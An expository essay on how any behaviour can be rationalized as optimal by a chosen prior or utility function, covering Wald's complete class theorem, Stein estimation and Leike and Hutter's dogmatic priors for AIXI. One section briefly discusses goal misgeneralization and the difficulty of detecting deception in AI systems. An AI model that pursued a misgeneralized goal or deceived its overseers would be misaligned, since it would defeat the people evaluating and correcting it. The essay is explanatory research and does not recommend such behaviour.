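# When any behaviour can be called optimal: trivial rationalization by a prior or a utility function

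## What it means to explain behaviour as optimal

Economists, psychologists, biologists and computer scientists often explain what a system does by showing that it is the best thing for the system to do, given what it believes and wants. A shopper buys the cheaper tin because she wants to save money and believes that both tins hold the same beans. A chess program leaves a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook. A known weakness of such explanations is that an interpreter who may choose the beliefs and wants after seeing the behaviour can explain almost any behaviour as the best choice of some agent. Calling the behaviour "optimal" then gives no information about it.

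In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the everyday version of such reasoning, which he calls the "intentional strategy". One treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. To *rationalize* a behaviour is to work in the opposite direction, from what the agent does to beliefs and goals under which no other action would have been better.

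### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, including situations that never arise. A chess player's policy, for example, covers positions that none of her games will reach. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, distinguish two ways of characterizing an agent, either by writing down its policy directly or by writing down an optimization problem whose solution is that policy. The optimization problem gives more information because it also ranks the policies that the agent did not follow. But they warn that a policy is optimal only relative to an objective, and that one can engineer an objective to make any policy optimal.

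An agent's initial beliefs are its *prior*, the probabilities it gives to possible states of the world before it observes anything. In *Bayesian updating*, the agent responds to an observation by multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of that observation in that state, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

Its wants enter as a *utility function*, a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. (Statisticians more often use a *loss function*, which is utility with the sign reversed.) Since the agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, it compares actions by *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

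$$E[U \mid x] = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, U(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is an action, $y$ is the world's response, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $y$ given $x$. An action is optimal if no other action has a higher expected utility.

Many problems in AI run over a long series of choices, and researchers usually model them as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a *reward function*, which pays out a number at each step, usually depending on the state and the action. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value of a policy $\pi$, in the notation of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, is the discounted sum that the agent can expect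 if it follows $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, one unit of reward at every step for ever adds up to 10.

### A machine that turns left

Suppose a small wheeled machine turns left at every junction. An interpreter has at least three ways to explain this behaviour as optimal.

The machine may be optimising a reward function that favours left turns for their own sake. If each junction is a state, and the reward is 0 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, then always turning left scores 0 and any policy that turns right even once scores less, so always turning left is the only optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result in one line by giving reward 0 to every action that the policy might take and −1 to every other action. The proof uses no information about the policy except which actions it might take.

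Always turning left can also be optimal for a machine with an ordinary reward if its prior makes turning right risky enough. Suppose the machine earns one unit at each junction where it turns left, and its prior covers two worlds. In the open world, each right turn earns two units. In the punishing world, the first right turn ends all income for good. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the punishing world, and let $\gamma$ again be 0.9. Turning left forever is worth 10. Trying a right turn is worth 20 in the open world, because the machine can then keep turning right, and nothing in the punishing world, so its expected value is $20(1-p)$. Turning left is therefore better whenever $p$ is above one half. The prior need not be extreme, since at $p = 0.6$ trying a right turn is worth only 8.

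Experience will not correct the machine's belief either. A left turn gives one unit of reward in both worlds, so the reward is equally probable in both, and Bayesian updating leaves $p$ at 0.6 even after a thousand left turns. If the world is in fact open, the machine gets only half the reward it could have, but turning left is still optimal given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic prior" of this kind for every computable policy. Under that prior, the agent keeps following the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above a chosen minimum.

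The third recipe is indifference. If every reward is zero, all policies score zero, so turning left forever is as good as anything else. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions this reward function as a silly but always available answer to the question of what an expert is trying to achieve. A prior can have the same effect. Leike and Hutter also built an "indifference prior" for an agent with a finite lifetime, under which nothing the agent does changes what it receives. Indifference is the weakest explanation of the three because the machine's left turn depends on how it breaks ties, which the recipe doesn't specify. Taste and fear each make the left turn strictly better than the right turn.

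Taste, fear and indifference recur, with heavier machinery, in the theorems about priors and reward functions.

### Existence, uniqueness, exclusion

We can ask three questions about any claim that some behaviour is optimal, whether the behaviour is that of a statistician's estimator, a human eye or a language model. Does some prior or utility function fit the behaviour (*existence*)? Is it the only one that fits (*uniqueness*)? What behaviour would have ruled it out (*exclusion*)?

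Three different explanations make the left-turning machine's behaviour optimal, so the explanation is not unique. Watching the machine for longer would not help, because it always does the same thing. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, notes that the difficulty is general. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, and even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Dennett points out that one could unplug a thermostat's control mechanism from the boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes its "beliefs" beliefs about heat. If the system becomes more complex, with senses, geographical knowledge and a choice of fuel suppliers, fewer alternative readings fit it. Dennett thinks that eventually only one is left in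 practice, though never in principle.

The explanation of the left-turning machine as optimal is weakest at ruling out other behaviour. If the machine had turned right at every junction, the same recipes would have worked with the directions swapped. If it had alternated, or followed an arbitrary sequence of lefts and rights, the interpreter could have chosen a utility function that rewarded that. Its behaviour is *trivially rationalizable*, meaning that the method that rationalizes it would have worked for any other behaviour too.

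A method that can explain any behaviour as optimal is trivial, but a particular explanation it produces may still have content. If an interpreter says "This machine values left turns" and stands by it, the claim rules out a right turn at the next junction. But an interpreter who is free to revise the claim can fit it to any turn. If the machine turns left at ten junctions and right at the eleventh, the interpreter can say that it valued left turns at the first ten and a right turn at the eleventh. The reward function is then a *free parameter*, a part of the explanation that the interpreter may choose after seeing the behaviour. The prior and the list of what counts as an outcome can also be free parameters. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) observes that if an outcome may be a whole history, then any history fits, because the agent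 could have a utility function that ranks that history highest.

Because the reward function is a free parameter, the hypothesis "the machine is optimal for some reward function" fits all 1,024 possible sequences of turns over ten junctions. If it spreads its probability evenly over them, ten lefts in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024, the same as for a machine that tosses a coin. The ten left turns are therefore no evidence that the machine is optimizing anything. If the reward function must instead favour the same direction at every junction, only two sequences are optimal, all left and all right. If these are equally probable, ten lefts has a probability of one half. The observation then favours this restricted hypothesis over the coin by 512 to 1, and the hypothesis also predicts a left turn at junction eleven.

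The psychologists Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, made the corresponding complaint about their own field, where theories with free parameters often gained support by fitting data closely. They argue that a reader needs to know what the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule that out, and whether other results were likely. The same questions apply to the machine. One left turn would not distinguish the fixed preference from the coin, but ten do. If a wall blocked the right-hand road at every junction, though, even ten left turns would show almost nothing, because the machine could not have turned right.

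Dennett saw this danger for the intentional strategy and illustrated it with a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, so it rationally stays put. Dennett's answer is that we learn nothing from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit. The strategy is useful in chess. A typical position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and someone who treats the opponent as a player trying to win can rule out the rest before the opponent moves.

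### Marr's computational level

Much of the scientific work that explains behaviour as optimal uses a framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system can be studied at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Studying the problem, which Marr called the *computational level*, means asking what the system computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition is the operation that meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles paid for separately cost the same as one, and returning an item cancels its price. According to *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (Shagrir, 2010), answering the "why" means explaining why the computed function is appropriate for the task. Later writers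 disagree about what the computational level describes, and Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) list several readings. On a descriptive reading, a computational theory mainly specifies the mathematical function that the system in fact computes. On a normative reading, it states an idealized competence, and actual performance may fall short of it. Love (2015) compares the computational level of a digital computer to a program's specification, which programs often violate. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) treats Bayesian inference as a norm in the same way, and suggests that people depart from statistical optimality because the brain takes shortcuts to save computation.

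"Optimal" can therefore describe what a system does or set a standard that the system may fail to meet, and trouble starts when a writer slides from one use to the other. The shortfall of a policy $\pi$ against a utility function $U$ is the gap between the best available score and its own:

$$\Delta(\pi, U) = \max_{\pi'} J_U(\pi') - J_U(\pi)$$

If the interpreter chooses $U$ before looking at $\pi$, say as one unit for each parcel delivered, the left-turning machine may fall far short of the optimum. If the interpreter looks at $\pi$ first and then picks a $U$ for which $\pi$ is best, the shortfall is zero, and the same method would give zero for every other policy. Similarly, a cash register that charges 13 for items priced at 7 and 5 is faulty if the standard is addition, but no register could be faulty if the standard were whatever function it computes.

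### Aims and untested situations

Engineers train an AI system in one set of situations and release it into others, not all of which they can test. The main practical reason for asking what a trained system aims at is that its aim, if it has one, may let us predict what it will do in untested situations. We cannot predict this from a record of past behaviour by itself, or from a utility function that merely copies the record.

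For trained systems, the training objective is an obvious candidate for the problem in Marr's sense. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends starting there, since people wrote the objective down explicitly and understand it better than they understand the resulting system. Another advantage is that the objective exists before the behaviour, so the system can fail to meet it. The system may not aim at the objective itself, however. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a kind of failure in which an agent, placed in an environment unlike its training, still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward, and so scores badly on the intended one. The left-turning machine could have such a history. Suppose its makers rewarded it for reaching the exit, in mazes where the exit always lay to the left. In those mazes "it seeks the exit"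 and "it likes left turns" fit its behaviour equally well, and they predict different behaviour only when somebody moves the exit.

A suitable test can also distinguish the three recipes. Suppose the machine watches another machine turn right unharmed, and that the punishment, if it were real, would have struck any machine. Under the fear recipe, the machine then starts turning right, because what it saw had probability zero in the punishing world, and updating rules that world out. Under the taste recipe it keeps turning left, and indifference yields no prediction.

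Tests of this kind are harder to run on language models, because neither the beliefs nor the goals are known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it has probably just learned a habit. A researcher can similarly vary a language model's prompt, but this may also change what the model believes, and then the researcher no longer knows which belief to hold fixed while inferring the goal. Smith and colleagues conclude that claims about a current model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and at worst possibly underdetermined.

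Even if we assume that a system is competent and optimal, its past behaviour may not determine what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make this assumption and also give the observer a record of the system's decisions and rewards. The observer still does not know the system's model of the world, and different models can make different actions optimal in the new environment. The observer can therefore infer only a range of possible actions, which may be narrow or wide.

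## Wald's complete class theorem, with a few possible worlds and with every computable one

An interpreter who may choose only the prior has much less freedom than one who may also choose what the agent wants. In 1947 the statistician Abraham Wald published a theorem about the first case. It concerns *decision rules*, which give the action to take in a single decision for each thing the agent might observe. Suppose we fix the possible worlds, the loss from each action in each world, and the probability of each observation in each world. Then, under some conditions, a rule is optimal for some prior exactly when no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This comparison requires no prior, and some rules fail it.

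A short list of possible worlds can exclude many rules, but a list of every world that a computer could simulate excludes none.

### Four rules for a leaking pipe

A plumber has to say whether a pipe behind a wall leaks. The lamp on her detector lights with probability 0.8 if the pipe leaks (state 1) and with probability 0.3 if the pipe is sound (state 2). Her loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which statisticians call 0-1 loss.

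The *risk function* of a rule is its expected loss in each state of the world. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, writes it as

$$R(\delta,\theta) = \sum_y L(\delta(y),\theta)\, f(y;\theta)$$

where $\delta(y)$ is the action that the rule $\delta$ gives for observation $y$, $L$ is the loss, and $f(y;\theta)$ is the probability of $y$ in state $\theta$. If the plumber follows the lamp, she is wrong about a leaking pipe whenever the lamp stays dark, which has probability 0.2, and wrong about a sound pipe whenever it lights, which has probability 0.3. With two observations and two answers, she has four rules to choose from.

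| Rule | Risk if the pipe leaks | Risk if it is sound | Prior probability of a leak that makes the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "leak" | 0 | 1 | 7/9 or more |
| Always say "sound" | 1 | 0 | 3/11 or less |
| Follow the lamp | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3/11 to 7/9 |
| Reverse the lamp | 0.8 | 0.7 | none |

One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Following the lamp dominates reversing it. No rule dominates any of the three rules other than reversing, so those three are *admissible*. They include always saying "leak", which may look careless but is the only rule that never misses a leaking pipe.

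The last column comes from weighting the two risks by the plumber's prior probability of a leak, $p$. Her expected risk is $1-p$ if she always says "leak", $p$ if she always says "sound", $0.3-0.1p$ if she follows the lamp and $0.7+0.1p$ if she reverses it. Following the lamp has the lowest expected risk when $p$ is between 3/11 and 7/9, or roughly 0.27 and 0.78. The expected risk of reversing the lamp is $0.4+0.2p$ higher than that of following it, so reversing it is not optimal for any $p$.

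In terms of the three questions, a prior that makes following the lamp optimal exists but is far from unique, so anyone who sees the plumber follow the lamp learns only that her prior lies somewhere in a wide range. The claim that she is minimizing her expected loss does, however, exclude reversing the lamp.

### The prior as the direction of a line

A rule that minimizes expected risk under a prior is a *Bayes rule* for that prior. When the number of states is finite and all risks are finite, the theorem has two halves:

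- Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
- Every Bayes rule for a prior that gives each state a positive probability is admissible.

The easier half to prove is that a Bayes rule for a positive prior is admissible. If another rule dominated it, that rule would have lower risk in some state and no higher risk in any other. Because the prior gives every state positive weight, that rule would also have lower expected risk, so the original would not be a Bayes rule.

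*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives the full geometric proof that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule.

1. Plot each rule as a point with one coordinate per state, its risk in that state. The *risk set* $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all such points, including those of randomized rules. If the plumber tosses a coin to choose between two rules, her risk in each state is the average of theirs. The risk set therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex.
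2. Enlarge the risk set by adding every point that is at least as bad in all states as some point already in it. Call the result $\mathcal{R}_+$. It is still convex.
3. Let $r^*$ be the point of an admissible rule. It lies on the edge of $\mathcal{R}_+$. If it lay inside, $\mathcal{R}_+$ would contain a point slightly better in every state, and some rule would dominate the admissible one.
4. Through any edge point of a convex set one can draw a hyperplane (in two dimensions, a line) that leaves the whole set on one side. Let $\pi$ be the vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing towards the set. Then $\pi \cdot r \ge \pi \cdot r^*$ for every point $r$ in $\mathcal{R}_+$.
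5. No component of $\pi$ is negative. Making $r^*$ worse by an amount $t$ in state $j$ gives another point of $\mathcal{R}_+$ and changes the product by $t\pi_j$, which by step 4 cannot be below zero.
6. Divide $\pi$ by the sum of its components, so that they add up to one. They are now probabilities, and $\pi \cdot r$ is the expected risk $\sum_j \pi_j R(\delta,\theta_j)$. By step 4, no rule has a lower expected risk than the admissible rule, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule for the prior $\pi$.

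The plumber's risk set is a parallelogram with her four rules at the corners. Expected risk is constant along lines of slope $-p/(1-p)$. The two edges that meet at the corner for following the lamp have slopes of −3.5 and −0.375, which correspond to $p = 7/9$ and $p = 3/11$. A line through that corner with any slope between these touches the parallelogram nowhere else. A line can also touch the parallelogram at the opposite corner, for reversing the lamp, but its perpendicular pointing towards the set has a negative component, and a probability cannot be negative.

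The proof depends on randomized rules. *Complete Class* (abramdemski, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two worlds and four actions, one of which is dominated by all the others. Of the remaining three, action A is worth 2 in both worlds, B is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and C is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither B nor C dominates A, yet no prior makes A optimal. If the agent may choose between B and C by tossing a fair coin, it can expect 5.5 in each world, and this mixture dominates A.

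### Zero probabilities and limits

The perpendicular vector may have a component equal to zero, so the prior that supports an admissible rule may give some state no probability at all. In a comment on *Complete Class*, a reader who writes as jessicata describes a forecaster who has to state a probability $x$ that a coin will land heads. The loss is the squared error, $(1-x)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $x^2$ if it lands tails. A forecaster who always says zero is admissible, since any other forecast does worse when the coin lands tails. But a forecaster whose prior probability of heads is $q$ minimizes the expected loss

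$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2$$

by saying exactly $q$. Only a prior that rules out heads entirely makes zero the best forecast. abramdemski calls such a prior "dogmatic", and corrected the post, which had originally promised a prior with positive weight on every state.

Short statements of the theorem can easily get the condition on the prior wrong. In Rougier's version, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some positive prior. The forecaster who always says zero is a counterexample, because that rule is admissible but isn't a Bayes rule for any positive prior. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) allows any prior in both directions, which wrongly makes every Bayes rule admissible. Suppose the plumber's lamp always lit when the pipe leaked. If she were certain of a leak, always saying "leak" would be a Bayes rule with an expected risk of zero, but following the lamp would dominate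 it, because she would be right about every leaking pipe and some sound ones too.

The trouble can arise only if the forecaster has infinitely many possible forecasts. With finitely many observations and actions, the risk set has flat faces and corners, and each admissible rule is optimal under some prior that gives every world positive probability. This shape also explains why a wide range of priors make the plumber's rule optimal. The forecaster's risk set has a smooth edge, so the prior can be worked out exactly from each forecast.

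With infinitely many states the result is weaker again. Polson and Zantedeschi assume that the set of rules is compact and that risk cannot jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of rules. Under conditions of this kind, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. A standard case is a single measurement $X$ of an unknown quantity, with a normally distributed error of variance 1 and squared-error loss. If the prior is a normal distribution around zero with variance $\tau^2$, the Bayes estimate is

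$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}\,X$$

which is $0.9X$ for a variance of 9 and $0.99X$ for a variance of 99. Reporting $X$ itself is admissible, but no prior makes it the Bayes estimate. The prior would have to spread its probability evenly over an infinite line, and such a spread cannot add up to one.

### Respectable rules that the theorem excludes

The theorem excludes foolish rules such as reversing the lamp, but it also excludes rules that statisticians have used for generations.

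The best-known case is due to the statistician Charles Stein. Suppose we want to estimate several unrelated quantities at once, each from one measurement with the same normal error, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. The obvious method is to report each measurement unchanged. Stein showed that with three or more quantities this method is inadmissible, because an estimator that pulls all the measurements towards a common point can dominate it. The standard estimator of this type pulls them towards zero. With ten quantities whose true values are all zero, it cuts the expected loss from 10 to 2. Its expected loss is lower than the obvious method's whatever the true values are, though the difference can be slight. Rougier recalls that the result caused great consternation.

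Polson and Zantedeschi give another example, in which a forecaster predicts the next toss of a coin from the tosses so far. The loss is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A natural forecast for the probability of heads is the frequency of heads so far. After three heads in three tosses, this forecast is 1, and the loss is infinite if tails comes up. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count gives 3.5/4, or 0.875, and the loss is always finite. The adjusted forecast is a Bayes rule, and it dominates the frequency for every coin that can land on either side.

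Both examples have infinitely many possible worlds, one for every set of true values or every bias of the coin. That does not by itself make the theorem trivial, as long as the interpreter fixes the loss and the probabilities of the observations in advance.

Rougier points out, however, that an admissible rule need not be better than an inadmissible one in every state. A plumber who ignores her lamp and tosses a coin has a risk of 0.5 in each state, which is inadmissible because following the lamp dominates it. Always saying "leak" is admissible, but it is worse than the coin whenever the pipe is sound.

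The theorem also does not show that an agent with an admissible rule holds or uses the prior that supports it. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, imagines a farmer who values only apples. In a normal world, planting apples yields ten apples. In a weird world, planting apples yields only carrots, while planting carrots yields five apples. A farmer who is 99% sure that the world is normal should plant apples, for an expected harvest of 9.9 apples. Planting carrots has an expected harvest of only 0.05 apples, but it is still admissible because no other choice does as well in the weird world. An interpreter who saw him plant carrots and knew nothing else about his beliefs would credit him with a strong belief in the weird world, which he does not hold.

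jessicata makes a related point using groups of people. The same geometry applies if each "state" is a person and each coordinate is that person's loss, and the perpendicular vector then gives the weight of each person's interests in the group's decision. Two people may reach an efficient agreement by a bargaining procedure that uses no weights. Afterwards an observer can find weights for which their agreement is the best one, but the weights describe the result and played no part in reaching it. jessicata adds that this also works as a criticism of Bayesianism, and abramdemski largely agrees.

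### Dividing the worlds more finely

Suppose we watch the plumber for a month and she reverses the lamp every time. An interpreter determined to call her optimal can do so in two ways.

One way to make reversing the lamp optimal is to revise the loss. Perhaps she would rather be wrong because she earns more from repeat visits. If a right answer has a loss of 1 and a wrong answer a loss of 0, reversing the lamp has risks of 0.2 and 0.3, the same as following it had under the original loss. Reversing the lamp is then optimal for any prior between 3/11 and 7/9.

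The other is to revise the probabilities of the signal. She may think somebody wired the lamp backwards, so that it lights with probability 0.2 when the pipe leaks and 0.7 when it is sound. Then reversing the lamp again has risks of 0.2 and 0.3. Either story could be true, and talking to the plumber or looking at the wiring would help to test it. But an interpreter who looks for a story only after seeing what she does could have found one for any of her four rules.

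If we describe the worlds in enough detail, revising the signal's probabilities becomes a change to the prior rather than to the set-up. *Complete Class* recommends the more detailed description because an argument that agents ought to have probabilities should not begin by assuming that they already know the probability of each observation in each world. The post's example is a thermometer that may misread. We can split the world in which the temperature is zero into two, one in which the thermometer reads zero and one in which it reads one degree. Each world then determines the reading, so the prior covers all the uncertainty, including measurement error.

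For the plumber this gives four worlds: leak and lit, leak and dark, sound and lit, sound and dark. Suppose she says "leak" with probability $a$ when the lamp is lit and with probability $b$ when it is dark. Her risks in the four worlds, in that order, are

$$1-a,\quad 1-b,\quad a,\quad b$$

and they add up to 2 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A rule that dominated another would need a lower total, so no rule dominates any other. Reversing the lamp is now admissible, and so is everything else the plumber could do.

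It is easy to find priors that support reversing the lamp. If all four worlds are equally probable, every rule has an expected risk of 0.5, so the plumber has no reason to prefer one over another. If the plumber instead believes the lamp is badly wired, and so assigns a probability of 0.4 each to "leak and dark" and "sound and lit" and 0.1 to each of the other two worlds, reversing the lamp has an expected risk of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for always giving the same answer and 0.8 for following the lamp.

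The theorem still excludes some actions. If the plumber could also knock down the wall, at a loss of 2 in every world, no prior would make this the best choice. To rationalize every action after every observation, the list of worlds must also include, for each action, a world in which that action has the lowest loss. Carlsmith, who credits the idea to Katja Grace, gives the example of a person at a desk who stabs a pencil into their own eye. Stabbing is admissible if, in one of the possible worlds, watching gods will give the greatest reward for it and a smaller reward for doing it any less reliably. Any pattern of twitching can be made admissible in the same way.

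It also extends to long sequences of decisions. Take any policy $f$, which gives an output $f(X)$ after each history $X$. Let the prior be that the universe ends after $N$ steps with probability $2^{-N}$, and that the agent receives one unit of reward if its last output was the one $f$ prescribes. At each step there is then an even chance that the current output is the last, so following $f$ is worth half a unit every time and no departure from it is worth anything. Since $f$ was arbitrary, the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility under *some* prior over such worlds excludes no behaviour at all. (An interpreter who may divide outcomes finely can do the same with a utility function.)

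Carlsmith still counts the theorem in favour of expected utility, because in small examples admissibility rules out a large share of the possible policies. That seems fair for small examples, but elsewhere how much the theorem excludes depends on who wrote the list of possible worlds and when they wrote it.

### AIXI

The universe that might end at any moment and rewards one arbitrary policy is contrived. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent called AIXI with a more principled prior, which includes every possible world and favours the simple ones. Such a prior might seem to leave little room for such contrived examples.

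AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. It takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior covers all computable environments, meaning roughly those that some computer program could simulate. AIXI mixes them into a single prediction,

$$\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu$$

where $\nu$ is an environment and $w_\nu$ its weight, which is positive for every environment on the list. The usual weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit description about one in a million. AIXI updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under $\xi$. No computer could run it, because finding the shortest programs is not a computable task, but theorists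 have used it as a standard for what an ideal agent would do.

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, more formally, on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for pure prediction. A translator of fixed length can convert programs from one machine to another, so switching machines changes the number of mistakes an ideal predictor can make by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI. A predictor sees the next symbol whether or not its guess was right, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, so a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the actions that would correct that prior.

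Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* requires a known lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose each action is a 0 or a 1. They take an ordinary universal machine and put a scrambler in front of it. The scrambler has a key of $m$ random bits and flips the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. With a lifetime of three steps there are eight equally probable keys, so whatever three actions the agent chooses, the machine is equally likely to receive any of the eight possible sequences. The agent's actions therefore don't affect the probabilities of what it observes, and every policy is optimal.

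### The dogmatic prior

The *dogmatic prior* makes one chosen policy strictly better than any alternative. It is built with the fear recipe used for the left-turning machine, but the list of possible worlds now includes every computable one.

Let $\pi$ be any computable policy and $\xi$ any mixture of the kind AIXI uses. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. After the first departure it gives a reward of 0 for ever, which they call hell. They then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and form a new mixture:

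$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

The mixture $\xi'$ gives every computable environment a positive weight because $\xi$ does. The weights in such a mixture need not add up to one. In $\xi'$, $\nu$ has a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has a share of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.909 and 0.091 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

As with the left-turning machine, following $\pi$ never changes these shares, because both components give every observation the same probability. Now compare the agent's options after any history in which it has followed $\pi$. Leike and Hutter scale values so that a reward of 1 for ever is worth 1. A departure from $\pi$ is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most

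$$\frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 0.091$$

overall. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth the same under both components, namely whatever $\xi$ predicts for it. If that is more than 0.1, continuing is the only optimal choice.

abramdemski's dogmatic priors give some world a probability of zero, whereas Leike and Hutter's gives every computable world a positive probability. The agent can therefore have this fear without ruling out any computable world, so requiring an agent to rule nothing out does not remove the problem.

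A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and $\pi$ gets only one bit in three right. Its average reward of 1/3 is well above 0.1, so AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior goes on getting one bit in three right, while someone tossing a coin would get half. The result does not extend to an agent that cares only about the next reward. Such an agent predicts well because the prospect of losing later rewards does not affect its choices.

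The agent's own forecasts would not reveal the problem either. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value as it follows that policy. The dogmatic agent is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently, and since it never does, it never sees evidence of the error.

### Every policy is optimal somewhere

The dogmatic prior works only while the policy's expected reward stays above $\varepsilon$. For an agent with a finite lifetime, this condition can always be met. The agent could live through only finitely many histories, and $\xi$ gives the policy some positive expected reward after each of them, so the interpreter can choose an $\varepsilon$ smaller than all of these values. Leike and Hutter conclude that with a finite lifetime every policy is an AIXI: for each policy there is a prior over all computable environments that makes it the only optimal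 one after every history that it could itself produce. The result does not cover what the agent would do after histories that its own actions rule out. With an infinite lifetime the result is only slightly weaker, since discounting makes the distant future unimportant. For each computable policy, some version of AIXI earns almost the same expected reward as that policy in every environment.

Admissibility does not help here, because every policy is admissible when the list includes all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this, calling the property Pareto optimality. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI has it and counted it among AIXI's merits. If some policy dominated $\pi$, the two policies would act differently after some history. Consider an environment that produces the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one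 $\pi$ takes, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the policy that supposedly dominated it, which is a contradiction. The environment is on the list even when $\pi$ is not computable, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action.

Like the plumber's four finely divided worlds, the set of all computable worlds contains at least one world that favours any given policy. The proof does not use a prior, so the choice of universal machine does not affect it.

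The same freedom undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and made this precise as the average of its values in all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score if its prior is the same as the measure. Leike and Hutter show that with a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can instead score arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly if its prior stays fixed and the measure changes. If the measure gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever, AIXI scores at most 0.01,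 while a policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Under a suitable measure, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The score is therefore informative only if somebody fixed the universal machine before looking at the agent.

### Natural machines and forced exploration

A defender of AIXI could reply that the scrambler and the hell environment are unnatural, and that a sensible universal machine would not give them short programs. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They describe how Markus Müller looked for a preferred distribution over universal machines, based on how easily each can simulate the others, and found that no such distribution exists.

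Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some reference machine. This works well against the indifference prior, whose translator in one direction takes up to $m$ bits and would be very long for an agent with a long lifetime. It works less well against the dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine can run programs for the reference machine with at most $\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ extra bits, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Translating in the other direction takes at most a constant number of bits plus the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the policy and of $\varepsilon$. The requirement would therefore exclude dogmatism about complicated policies, which need long translators, but allow it about simple ones such as "do nothing". It also doesn't specify which reference machine to use.

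Choosing a machine in advance, even arbitrarily, would help someone interpreting an agent's behaviour. The behaviour could then contradict the claim that the agent is optimal under that machine's prior, although nobody could check this exactly, because AIXI is not computable.

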